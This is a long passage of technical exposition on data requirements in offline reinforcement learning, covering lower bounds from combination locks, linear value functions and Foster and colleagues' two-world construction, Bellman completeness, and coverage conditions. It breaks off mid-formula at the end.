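The lock needs one state for each position and one for failure. With $S < H+1$ states, it can have only $S-1$ positions, which is why $S-1$ appears in the exponent. For discounted problems, the horizon is replaced by the number of steps after which a reward of 1 is discounted to $2\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the lock can have 22 positions.

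The same construction shows why the uniform policy is the best choice when the correct actions are unknown. Suppose a policy picks its favourite action 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. The lock opens about once in 9,500 episodes if the favourite is correct at every position, but only once in $5^{10}$ (about 9.8 million) if it is always wrong. Any non-uniform policy makes some lock harder to open, so the uniform policy has the best worst case, though not the best result on every lock.

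Under SA-sampling, a polynomial number of samples is enough, of order $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ ignoring logarithmic factors. Xiao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for algorithms whose policies depend only on the current state. The argument is similar to the one for the lock. However the draws are divided among the $SA$ state-action pairs, at least one pair gets a share of $1/(SA)$ or less, and the crucial difference in the hard environment is at that pair. With a behaviour policy, the difference can lie behind a whole sequence of unlikely actions, whose probabilities multiply. Doubling both the number of positions, from ten to twenty, and the effective horizon raises the polynomial formula about 15-fold and the exponential one about a millionfold.

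### Where the bounds meet

Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound. With data from the uniform policy, they state that the plug-in method, which computes the best policy for transition probabilities estimated from counts, succeeds with about

$$\frac{S^3A^{\min(S,H)+2}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and that the same proof covers a fixed horizon. They obtain the same rate for a pessimistic method, one that chooses a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data are thin.

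The key step is to bound the ratio of any policy's occupancy to the uniform policy's. At each step, the uniform policy picks the other policy's action with probability $1/A$. Its probability of following any given path of $t$ steps is therefore at least $A^{-t}$ times the other policy's, so the ratio at step $t$ is at most $A^t$. For a fixed horizon $H$ no longer than the number of states, this establishes that the number of samples blind collection needs grows like $A^H$, up to polynomial factors.

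For longer horizons, the upper bound relies on a second claim, that the ratio never exceeds $A^S$. The proof treats the uniform policy as equivalent to picking one action at random for each state at the start of the episode and keeping it. The two differ if an episode can return to a state, because the uniform policy picks again on each visit. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and in the first state one action stays there and the other leaves for good. At the tenth step, a policy that always stays is in the first state and stays again with probability 1, while the uniform policy does so with probability $1/1{,}024$. The ratio is therefore 1,024, which exceeds the claimed limit of $2^2 = 4$.

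This leaves a gap in the proof, and the stated upper bound cannot hold in general. Suppose a lock has ten positions with two actions at each, and the right action advances the lock with probability $1/10$ and otherwise leaves the position unchanged. Given 200 steps, a policy that always picks the right action opens the lock more than 99% of the time. The uniform policy gets past each position with probability at most $1/11$, because it usually picks the wrong action before the lock advances. It therefore opens the lock with probability at most $1/11^{10}$, or about one in 26 billion, although $2^S$ is only 2,048. For a lock with $k$ positions and 20 steps allowed per position, $11^k$ grows faster than $2^k$ times any polynomial, so a long enough lock violates the bound.

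The lower bound is unaffected, and blind collection needs, if anything, more data than the paper concludes. With deterministic transitions, the number of states limits how much data is needed, since the shortest route to any reachable state takes at most $S-1$ steps. Even in the lock with unreliable actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the horizon if the number of positions stays fixed. This fits Xiao and colleagues' more general remark that offline learning is tractable when either the number of states or the horizon is fixed.

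The same kind of waiting makes the amount of data needed infinite when the aim is to maximize the average reward per step over unlimited time. Suppose the last position leads to a prize with a tiny probability $p$ and otherwise back to the start. A policy that keeps trying eventually gets the prize, and its long-run average is the same however long that takes. But for any finite log, there is a $p$ so small that the log almost certainly contains no prize. Xiao and colleagues use such an environment to prove that no finite amount of data is enough. With discounting or a fixed horizon, rewards that take too long to reach can be ignored.

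### Logs from people who know something

Choosing the behaviour policy blindly is realistic for a new environment where someone must approve the whole protocol before data collection begins. It is unrealistic for a hospital, where doctors have learned from training and experience. Even imperfect knowledge makes opening the lock much more likely. If a behaviour policy picks the right action 90% of the time at each of the ten positions, it opens the lock in 35% of episodes, and $C^*$ is about 2.9. If it picks the right action 50% of the time, it opens the lock once in 1,024 episodes, still a thousand times as often as the uniform policy.

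*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) also uses medical records as its example. Doctors rarely or never make certain decisions that would be bad for the patient, so the all-policy coefficient can be very large or infinite. This need not matter if the records cover good policies well, such as another doctor's policy.

Xiao and colleagues give a partial answer in a corollary about what they call warm starts. Even if the behaviour policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, a learner still needs exponentially many episodes in the worst case to get within $\varepsilon$. This is because the reward behind the lock is worth only about $2\varepsilon$ at the start of the episode. A policy that almost never opens the lock loses no more than that, but its log contains almost no information about how to gain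 the rest. Finding a good policy first and then using it to collect all the data therefore does not solve the problem in general.

So a policy's value doesn't determine what its log covers. The policy that picks the right action 90% of the time opens the lock in a third of its episodes, whereas a warm start may never open it. But the corollary is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the logs of competent people usually have such gaps. A hospital's record might lack a treatment sequence because the sequence is harmful, in which case the learner loses nothing by not seeing it, or because nobody has thought of trying it.

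The two groups disagree about which situation is typical. Liu and colleagues expect that data often support good policies well. Xiao and colleagues complain that promising results on benchmarks nearly always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic and likely to favour pessimistic methods. Researchers can't settle this from a log alone, because calculating $C^*$ requires the occupancy of the best policy, which the learner is trying to find.

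If $C^*$ is small, however, the guarantees are good. For environments small enough for a table, Chen and colleagues give a pessimistic method that needs a sample of order

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't need to know $C^*$. With near-expert data, this is about $A$ times less than the corresponding requirement with a generative model, because the data concentrate on the actions worth taking. Uniform data seem to fare badly in this formula, since $C^*$ can then be as large as $SA$. A refinement replaces any occupancy above $1/S$ by $1/S$ before taking the ratio. For uniform data, the refined coefficient is at most $A$, which brings the requirement back to $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$.

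Even when $C^*$ is infinite, a log can sometimes be used to find a policy better than the behaviour policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, citing a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues, states that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement in this case, which is true in the worst case but not on every problem. Suppose the doctors treat half of the patients at the first visit, everyone in poor condition but nobody in good condition at the second, and nobody at the third. $C^*$ is infinite because the best plan treats patients in good condition at the second visit, which the doctors never do. But the record covers the plan of treating everyone at the first visit and otherwise doing what the doctors do. That plan is worth 5.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the doctors' policy and 6 for the best plan.

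Liu and colleagues make this kind of result the goal. Their methods aim for the best policy that the data support, meaning one that rarely visits pairs whose share of the data is below a chosen threshold. It matters that the threshold applies to state-action pairs. The ratio in the concentrability coefficient is a product,

$$\frac{w_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}=\frac{w_h^\pi(s)}{\mu_h(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

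and some earlier methods checked only the second factor, whether an action was common in its state. An action can be common in a state that is itself very rare. In the paper's experiments on a lock with two actions and ten steps, methods that made only this check often failed to find the best policy, while the ones that filtered by pairs found it. With function approximation, single-policy coverage is a weaker help: *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that it isn't enough even together with realizability of $Q^*$ and Bellman completeness.

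### Linear value functions

The simplest function approximation assumes that $Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. Although there are only $d$ numbers to learn, a blind policy can still need to collect exponentially many samples. A table is the special case with one feature for each state, so Xiao and colleagues' lower bound for discounted problems still holds with $d$ in place of $S$.

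Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gives the learner much better data. An oracle knows every environment that might be the real one, though not which of them is, and chooses all the queries in advance. For each state-action pair in the resulting dataset, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many samples. The oracle can use either of two kinds of query:

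- *Policy-free queries* are a fixed set of state-action pairs, the same for every possible environment.
- *Policy-induced queries* are a set of deterministic policies, each with a starting state and a number of steps. The learner receives the answers for every pair that these policies can reach.

"Policy-induced" data is less restricted here than in Xiao and colleagues' paper, because the oracle chooses the starting states. For example, it could start at the tenth position of the lock, and 40 one-step queries would reveal the whole combination. Both kinds of query therefore make small environments easy, and the exponential gap that Xiao and colleagues find in the tabular case disappears.

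With linear value functions, both kinds can fail. Zanette proves that policy-induced queries can require a number exponential in $d$, even if the optimal value function is exactly linear. A similar bound holds for evaluating a target policy whose value function is linear. For $d\ge5$, the number is at least

$$\gamma\sqrt d\left(\frac{1}{2^{2.5}(1-\gamma)}\right)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=21$, this is more than 13 trillion queries. Since every answer is exact, repeating a query is no help.

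In the hard environment for finding a good policy, the learner chooses between a safe action worth $1/2$ and a continuous range of other actions. Each other action is a vector $a$ with nonnegative entries and length at most 1, and the environment has a hidden unit vector $w$. After action $a$, the process continues with probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma,\,1)$ and otherwise ends. The action also earns a reward of $\max(a^\top w-\gamma,\,0)$ in one version of the environment and nothing in the other. This reward is positive only if $a$ points almost exactly along $w$.

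In the first version, repeating $a=w$ earns $1-\gamma$ at every step, for a discounted total of 1, so it beats the safe action. In the second, the safe action is best. The value functions are linear in both versions. In the first, continuing is worth 1, so the value of action $a$ is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the chance of continuing, which equals $a^\top w$. In the second, every action except the safe one is worth 0. To tell the versions apart, the learner must query the small region around $w$. There are exponentially many such regions in $d$ dimensions, too many for a fixed set of queries to cover.

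An online learner needs only $d+1$ queries. It can work out $w$ from the chances of continuing after $d$ well-chosen actions, then query $w$ itself to see whether there is a reward. The offline learner can also work out $w$ from its data, but by then it can't make the last query. For $d=21$, the online learner needs 22 queries, while the offline learner needs trillions.

Learning from policy-free queries can require exponentially many answers under an even stronger assumption, that the value function of every policy is linear. As with SA-sampling, the choice of pairs reveals nothing about the environment, whereas the states that a policy reaches can help identify the environment. Zanette sees the contrast between the theorems as evidence of a sharp distinction between the two kinds of query. But these theorems are all lower bounds, so they don't establish how much policy-induced queries would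 help under the stronger assumption.

The difficulty also depends on the process never ending. With a fixed horizon and exact answers, $dH$ queries are enough. At the last step, the value is just the reward, so $d$ queries determine the weights, and the learner can work backwards with $d$ more for each earlier step. A discounted process has no last step to start from. If $(s',a')$ is the pair that follows $(s,a)$, a query provides only the equation

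$$\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,\phi(s',a')\big)^\top\theta=r(s,a).$$

The oracle can choose state-action pairs whose feature vectors $\phi(s,a)$ cover every direction, but the environment determines $\phi(s',a')$. If the differences between the two vectors all have no component in some direction, the data don't determine the weights in that direction.

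## Why full coverage with separate transitions can still fail

In the examples so far, offline learning failed because of gaps in the data's coverage. A random policy's log of the combination lock contains hardly any records of the last position. The gap in Zanette's linear environments is less obvious, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, point out that no data distribution could keep the all-policy coefficient bounded there. They also show that learning can fail even with full coverage. In their example, the data cover everything that any policy could do, with a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The learner can still need an arbitrarily large number of separate transitions to choose between two actions.

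### Bellman completeness

If the current estimate in fitted Q-iteration is $f$, the average target for a state-action pair, with unlimited data, is

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}V_f(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad V_f(s')=\max_{a'}f(s',a').$$

This function, $\mathcal Tf$, is the Bellman backup of $f$. A class $\mathcal F$ is Bellman complete if $\mathcal Tf\in\mathcal F$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. The regression can then fit the targets in every round. Realizability guarantees only that $\mathcal F$ contains the backup of $Q^*$, which is $Q^*$ itself.

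The additive class from the treatment example is complete. Good condition and treatment each add a fixed amount to the reward and 40 percentage points to the chance of good condition at the next visit, so the backup of an additive function is also additive.

Adding a single function to the learner's class can destroy completeness. Suppose the class contains only the true value function for each visit, so it is realizable and complete. Now add a function that is zero everywhere to the third-visit class. The learner's class still contains the true values, but the backup of the new function to the second visit is just the immediate reward, which is 7, 10, −3 and 0 for the four state-action pairs. The second-visit class contains only the function with values 16, 15, 2 and 1, so the learner's class is no longer complete. Chen and Jiang stress that a larger class can only help with realizability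 but may destroy completeness. If a neural network seems too small for completeness, a bigger one may therefore not help.

It might seem that a learner could avoid the repeated regressions by checking directly which candidate satisfies the Bellman equation. The obvious check is to compute the squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and its target for each recorded transition. For a given pair, the expected squared gap is

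$$\mathbb E\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma V_f(s'))^2\big]=\big(f(s,a)-(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V_f(s')\big].$$

The first term is the error we want to measure. The second comes from the randomness of the next state, and it can be large for the correct function and small for a wrong one. Two independent next states from the same pair would solve the problem, because the product of their gaps averages to the first term alone. A simulator can supply them, but a log from a large state space typically has only one record of each pair. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Chen and Jiang analyse a method that estimates the variance with a second regression and subtracts it. That regression must be able to represent $\mathcal Tf$, so the method also needs a form of completeness.

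### The conjecture

Chen and Jiang noticed that every existing guarantee based on the concentrability coefficient assumed more than realizability, and in 2019 they conjectured that this was unavoidable. They proposed that for some families of environments, no algorithm works if it knows only a class containing $Q^*$ and uses a number of samples polynomial in $1/(1-\gamma)$, the all-policy coefficient, $\ln|\mathcal F|$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. They let the learner see each state only through the values that the candidate functions assign to it, so that it couldn't exploit other knowledge of the family.

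They couldn't prove the conjecture, but they did find out why the usual kinds of hard example don't work:

- Lower bounds often use an exponentially long list of possible environments. However, a learner that knows a list $\mathcal M$ containing the true environment needs only about $C\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ samples, and the logarithm makes an exponentially long list manageable.
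- An example with few states fails too. If the data cover every pair evenly, the learner can merge the states that all candidates value equally and treat the result as a table. Realizability ensures that merged states have the same optimal values.

Foster and colleagues add that the transitions must be random. If they are deterministic, the variance term above disappears and the direct check works.

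A hard example therefore needs random transitions, very many states, and so many possible environments that even the logarithm of their number is large, but the class of candidate functions can be tiny. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) reduces the choice among many candidates to comparisons between two at a time. If learning from ordinary coverage were possible for every class of two functions, this method would extend it to larger classes.

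### Two worlds that look alike

Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture with an environment in which only the first action matters. In their version, the end states repeat forever and give a discounted reward at every step. The numbers here are for a three-step version in which each end state gives its reward once. Foster and colleagues note that the problem remains hard with this change.

1. In the start state, the safe action leads to an end state $W$, which pays $3/8$.
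2. The risky action leads to one of $m$ intermediate states, chosen uniformly from a hidden subset. The other intermediate states are decoys, which no policy can reach.
3. A reachable intermediate state leads to $X$, which pays 1, with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise to $Y$, which pays nothing.
4. A decoy leads to $Z$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to $Y$. The payment at $Z$ is $\alpha/\beta$.

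The learner is given all of this, but not which intermediate states are reachable or which of two sets of numbers applies. We call the two possible sets of numbers the low world and the high world, after the chance of success in each.

| | Low world | High world |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable share of intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of $X$ from a reachable state ($\alpha$) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of $Z$ from a decoy ($\beta$) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
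| Payment at $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the safe action | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | Safe | Risky |

Suppose the data contain transitions from intermediate states chosen uniformly, including decoys. The share that ends in $X$ is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18$ in the low world and $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18$ in the high world. The share that ends in $Z$ is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ in the low world and $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=\tfrac38$ in the high world. The remaining half ends in $Y$ in both. Because the overall frequencies are the same in both worlds, they can't be used to determine which first action is better. Other numbers also work, as long as these frequencies agree and the safe payment lies between the two values of the risky action.

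The reward at $Z$ allows the function class to be small. A decoy has value $\beta\times\alpha/\beta=\alpha$, the same as a reachable state, so the value function is the same for every choice of hidden subset. The class therefore needs only two candidates, $f_{\text{low}}$, which assigns $1/4$ to every intermediate state, and $f_{\text{high}}$, which assigns $1/2$. Since actions after the first have no effect, the correct candidate is the value function of every policy. This satisfies the stronger form of realizability, which covers all policies and not just the best one.

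The data cover every state-action pair that a policy can reach, because the ratio of the policy's probability of visiting a pair to that pair's share of the data is at most 16. The data distribution gives $1/8$ of its weight to the start state, $1/2$ to the intermediate states and $1/8$ to each of $W$, $X$ and $Y$, always split evenly between the two actions. Each pair at the start state therefore makes up $1/16$ of the data, and a policy can choose it with certainty, so the ratio is at most 16. The same calculation applies to $W$, $X$ and $Y$. A policy visits any particular reachable intermediate state with probability at most $4/m$, and each of its two pairs makes up $1/(4m)$ of the data, so the ratio is again at most 16. The data distribution gives no weight to $Z$, which needs no coverage because no policy can reach it.

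The data include transitions into $Z$ but none that start there, so they contain no rewards from $Z$. The rewards they do contain are the same in both worlds.

Both candidates also look consistent with the data. Averaged over all intermediate states, the targets are $\tfrac18\times1+\tfrac38\times\tfrac13=\tfrac14$ for $f_{\text{low}}$ and $\tfrac18\times1+\tfrac38\times1=\tfrac12$ for $f_{\text{high}}$, which match the values they assign. In the high world, $f_{\text{low}}$ is wrong about every intermediate state, but the errors cancel in the average. It is $1/4$ below its own backup on the reachable quarter and $1/12$ above it on the decoys. The average squared gap over the intermediate states is about 0.10 for $f_{\text{low}}$ and 0.25 for $f_{\text{high}}$ in both worlds, so a learner that minimizes it always chooses $f_{\text{low}}$ and takes the safe action.

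### Data from states that no policy reaches

Foster and colleagues' first theorem shows that for every $S\ge9$ and every discount factor $\gamma$ between $1/2$ and 1, there is a family of environments with at most $S$ states, two actions, two candidate functions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16. In each environment, one of the candidates is the value function of every policy. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ transitions falls short of the best value by at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ in some environment in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed constants.

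The learner in this theorem can see the identity of every state, so the result is stronger than the conjecture required. The proof treats the hidden subset as random and compares the distributions of datasets in the two worlds. With at most $m^{1/3}/20$ transitions, the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event, is at most $1/2$. So in at least one of the worlds, the learner picks the wrong first action at least a quarter of the time. If a hundred yes-or-no measurements describe an intermediate state, $m$ is about $10^{30}$, and the bound applies to datasets of up to 540 million transitions.

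With more data, the learner can match records that share a state. If a risky action from the start ends in a state where another record begins, the second record's outcome is evidence about $\alpha$. Among $n$ transitions, about $n/16$ are records of the risky action at the start and $n/2$ begin in an intermediate state, so the expected number of such matches is $n^2/(32m)$. Getting 40 matches takes about $36\sqrt m$ transitions. This family therefore requires an amount of data between order $m^{1/3}$ and order $m^{1/2}$. For the conjecture, it matters only that this requirement grows without limit while the coefficient, the effective horizon and the number of candidate functions stay fixed.

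This is consistent with Chen and Jiang's guarantee for a known list of environments. That guarantee also requires more data as $m$ increases, because the logarithm of the number of possible hidden subsets grows in proportion to $m$.

Foster and colleagues attribute the failure to strong over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. In a small environment, such records are merely wasted, because the learner sees each state often enough to know how it behaves and can ignore the irrelevant ones. Here the learner can't tell which records are irrelevant. Without the decoys, the share of intermediate records ending in $X$ would equal $\alpha$, and the problem would be easy. The concentrability coefficient doesn't capture this difference, because it increases when the data give too little weight to states that policies visit, but not simply because the data include other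 states. Adding the decoys raises the coefficient by at most a factor of four.

Evaluating a single policy is just as hard, because estimating the value of the risky action accurately enough to tell $1/4$ from $1/2$ would solve the original problem. The construction is also a special case of linear function approximation, with the values of $f_{\text{low}}$ and $f_{\text{high}}$ as its two features. It needs only three steps, whereas Zanette's examples rely on many features and an infinite horizon.

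### Forty episodes from the start

A learner that could act in the environment could solve this problem by taking the risky action 40 times, counting how often the episode ends in $X$, and choosing the risky action if the count is at least 15. This rule is wrong about 5% of the time in the low world and 4% in the high world, regardless of the number of intermediate states. A recorded log of 40 such episodes would work equally well, as would about 80 episodes from a behaviour policy that chooses its first action by a coin toss.

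These episodes differ from the data in the theorem both in their state frequencies and in their links. Either difference would be enough by itself:

- If we cut the 40 episodes into separate transitions, the second-step records still begin only in reachable states. The share that ends in $X$ is still $1/4$ or $1/2$, and the learner can apply the same rule.
- If we keep the theorem's frequencies for the first state of each run but let the runs continue, a run that begins with the risky action shows whether it ends in $X$ or $Y$. A run that begins in a decoy may enter $Z$ and reveal its payment, which settles the question at once.

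This example works only if the data frequencies can be chosen freely and the links between successive transitions are cut. The second-step records then come from a mixture that contains decoys, whereas a real episode would have continued from a reachable state.

A simulator lets the learner avoid this mixture. The learner can query the risky action at the start, then query the state where that transition ended. Each answer is a transition like those in the dataset, but the learner chose the second query based on the first answer. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work had proved that coverage together with realizability for every policy is enough for a learner that can interact with the environment from the states in the data.

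### Frequencies that a policy could produce

Foster and colleagues' second theorem partly addresses the objection that no behaviour policy could collect the data used in their first. In the second theorem, the data distribution is a mixture of distributions that policies produce at particular steps, so every state in it is reachable.

Simply making the decoys reachable would ruin the example, because some policy would then reach $Z$ fairly often, and a bounded coefficient would require the data to include records from $Z$. The learner could identify which world it was in from the reward in a single one of these records.

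The second construction therefore replaces $Z$ with another layer of intermediate states, which has its own hidden subset, and repeats this several times. The risky action leads to layer $l$ with probability proportional to $1/2^l$, and then to any state in that layer. States in the hidden subset lead to $X$ or $Y$ as before, while the others can lead to the hidden subset of the next layer. Only the last layer has a route to $Z$. With 20 layers, a policy reaches $Z$ at most about once in a million episodes. $Z$ can make up a similarly tiny share of the data without violating coverage, so a dataset of ordinary size will probably contain no record of its reward.

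To value the last layer, the learner has to solve the original puzzle without knowing the reward for $Z$. Valuing the layer before that requires the values of the last layer's hidden states, and so on back to the start. Foster and colleagues give this as the intuition for the full proof, which compares the datasets directly.

The failure comes from a problem called weak over-coverage, in which the data give substantial weight to states that policies seldom reach or can reach only at certain steps. For example, any state in the second layer can follow the start state, but only a hidden subset of them can follow a state in the first layer. Records from the whole second layer mix this subset with the other states, much as the decoys did earlier.

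The theorem allows any coefficient bound $C\ge64$. Again there are two actions and two candidate functions, and one candidate is the value function of every policy. Any algorithm fails by a constant amount on some member of the family if it uses fewer than

$$c\cdot\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

transitions. No guarantee can therefore be polynomial in both the coefficient and the effective horizon without also depending on the number of states. But the bound is weak when coverage is good. At $C=64$, the middle term is only 4, so the theorem excludes almost nothing, however large the state space. The term reaches a million at $C=640$, and then only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.95. The first theorem has no such limitation, since its coefficient stays at 16.

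Jia and colleagues still consider the data in both theorems somewhat unnatural, because the first includes unreachable states and the second records only the first two steps of each episode. They point out that the second construction relies heavily on concealing the later steps. This seems to follow from the layers, since the only intermediate states that can occur at the third step belong to hidden subsets. If the log included that step and its records were sorted by step, the learner could estimate the success rate of hidden states directly, without the mixture.

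This objection doesn't affect the theorems' main conclusion, that the coefficient and realizability do not together guarantee learning. But it limits what the theorems imply about a hospital's log, which normally follows patients beyond their second visit. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would avoid the difficulty, and later work found that the answer depends on which value functions the class contains.

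### Assumptions that rule out these examples

Bellman completeness makes learning possible under ordinary all-policy coverage, as the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration shows, but the function class in Foster and colleagues' first construction is not Bellman complete. In the high world, the backup of $f_{\text{low}}$ is $\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac12$ for a reachable state and $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ for a decoy. Each candidate function gives reachable states and decoys the same value, so the backup is not in the class.

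Adding that function to the class would reveal which states are reachable, since it equals $1/2$ on exactly those states. To avoid this, the class would have to include such a function for every possible reachable subset. With 100 intermediate states, a quarter of them reachable, that is about $2.4\times10^{23}$ functions. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to $m$, and so does the amount of data that the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires.

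Suppose the class consists of all functions that are constant on certain groups of states. Chen and Jiang prove that the class is then complete exactly when the states in each group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. This helps explain the failure. In Foster and colleagues' construction, the reachable states and the decoys have equal values, but only the reachable states can lead to $X$ and only the decoys can lead to $Z$. For linear classes, Che points out that neither completeness nor realizability for all policies implies the other.

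Some methods keep ordinary coverage and realizability but add a second class of functions that represent the ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data distribution. The learner uses this ratio to reweight its records. In this construction, the correct ratio for the risky action is zero on the decoys and positive on the reachable states. A class that contains the ratio for every hidden subset would be just as enormous.

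Xie and Jiang instead require more of the data. Their condition, pushforward coverage, asks that for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\le C_{\mathcal S},$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the share of the data that begins in $s'$. The starting distribution must satisfy the same bound, and every action must have a share of at least $1/C_{\mathcal A}$ in each state. Ordinary coverage concerns only the states that policies can reach from the start. Pushforward coverage also applies to the successors of unreachable states.

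Foster and colleagues' data violate this condition because decoys lead to $Z$ and no record begins there. If 1% of the data began at $Z$, $C_{\mathcal S}$ would be $0.75/0.01=75$ in the low world. A sample of 300 transitions would then have a 95% chance of including at least one record of the reward at $Z$, which would be enough to identify the world.

Under this condition, Xie and Jiang's algorithm learns with realizability alone. It compares the candidate functions in pairs:

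1. Round the values of both functions to a grid, and group the state-action pairs on which both rounded functions are constant.
2. Average the targets within each group, and measure how far each function is from the average of its own targets.
3. After all comparisons, choose the function whose largest error against any opponent is smallest.

Rounding the values of two functions sorts the state-action pairs into a limited number of groups, so estimating the group averages doesn't require much data. If one of the functions is $Q^*$, merging the pairs in a group barely distorts it, because they all have nearly the same optimal value. Comparisons without $Q^*$ may be meaningless, but a bad candidate is also compared with $Q^*$, and its error shows up there.

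The grouping also explains why ordinary coverage isn't enough. The averages describe an artificial environment in which all members of a group behave alike. In Foster and colleagues' example, every intermediate state falls into one group, so the risky action appears to lead to $Z$ with probability $3/8$. Errors about $Z$ then matter, even though no real policy reaches it. Pushforward coverage prevents this because it still holds after averaging. If every transition probability is at most $C_{\mathcal S}\,\mu(s')$, so is any average of them.

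The guarantee requires a sample of order

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8},\qquad C=C_{\mathcal S}C_{\mathcal A},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square of the formula for fitted Q-iteration, so halving the permitted error multiplies the amount of data by 16 instead of 4. The condition also restricts the environment itself. If an action leads to $s'$ with certainty, at least a share $1/C_{\mathcal S}$ of the data must begin in $s'$, and there is room for at most $C_{\mathcal S}$ such states. A deterministic environment with a large number of states therefore can't satisfy it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) makes the related complaint that Xie and Jiang weaken the assumption about functions only by adopting a data assumption even stronger than all-policy coverage.

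Xie and Jiang had found that their own algorithm can fail under ordinary coverage if someone deliberately leaves certain states out of the data. They considered the example contrived and hoped that a better algorithm might avoid the problem. Foster and colleagues' theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid it under ordinary coverage in general, and they conclude that the pushforward coverage requirement cannot be relaxed substantially. That conclusion may be too strong, because Xie and Jiang also describe a simple case in which the data come from the policy of interest and their method works even though pushforward coverage fails. They infer that their algorithm needs a condition somewhere between the two kinds of coverage, but they leave open how to state it.

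## What keeping episodes whole can add

Foster and colleagues' data differ from an ordinary log in their state frequencies and in lacking links between transitions, so their theorems don't show how much harm the missing links do alone. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, by Liu, Snyder and Wei, gives an example that isolates this harm. A real behaviour policy produces the state frequencies, and one complete episode is enough to solve the problem, but separate transitions from the same policy may not give the learner enough information to solve it.

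### Two hidden groups

An episode in this example has three steps.

1. In the start state, the learner chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 point with probability $\tfrac12$, the other with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$.
2. The next state comes uniformly from one of two hidden groups, each with $m$ middle states. The better-paying first action leads to group $W_B$ and the other to group $W_A$. A middle state offers only one action, which pays nothing and leads to state $A$ from the first group or state $B$ from the second.
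3. In $A$ or $B$, the learner chooses between $x$, $y$ and $z$. One of $x$ and $y$ is harmful, but the learner doesn't know which.

| Last action | Reward in $A$ | Reward in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful one of $x$ and $y$ | −2 | −2 |
| The other one | 1 | 0 |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |

The behaviour policy picks $u$ and $v$ equally often and always ends with $z$. The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then $z$, for a total of $\tfrac32+\Delta$. Its concentrability coefficient is 2, but the all-policy coefficient is infinite because no record contains $x$ or $y$.

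The learner has four candidate value functions, one for each combination of which first action is better and which last action is harmful. The class contains $Q^*$ and is Bellman complete. In both $A$ and $B$ the best last action has reward 1, so every candidate gives every middle state the value 1, and the candidates contain no information about the groups.

So the learner knows the value of every middle state exactly and still doesn't know what to do. Trying $x$ or $y$ could bring either a small gain or a loss of 2 points. That leaves $z$, which gives a reward only in $B$, so the learner has to work out which first action leads to $B$. The right first action followed by $z$ is worth $\tfrac32+\Delta$, and the wrong one followed by $z$ is worth $\tfrac12$.

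A learner with separate transitions can find out in two ways. It can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, but with $\Delta=0.001$ it needs about 2.7 million first-step records to pick the better one with 95% confidence. Or it can match a first-step record with a second-step record that begins in the middle state where the first one ended. With a million middle states, it needs about 1,000 records of each step to expect one match.

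One whole episode is enough to determine the answer. If it begins with $u$, the answer is $u$ when it passes through $B$ and $v$ when it passes through $A$.

### The bound for separate transitions

Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that no cleverer method can do much better than these two. They draw the environment at random from all versions of the example, with every possible division of the middle states. The data are the same whichever of $x$ and $y$ is harmful, so a learner can only improve its average result by switching to $z$. Its expected loss is then at least

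$$\tfrac12(1+\Delta)(1-D),$$

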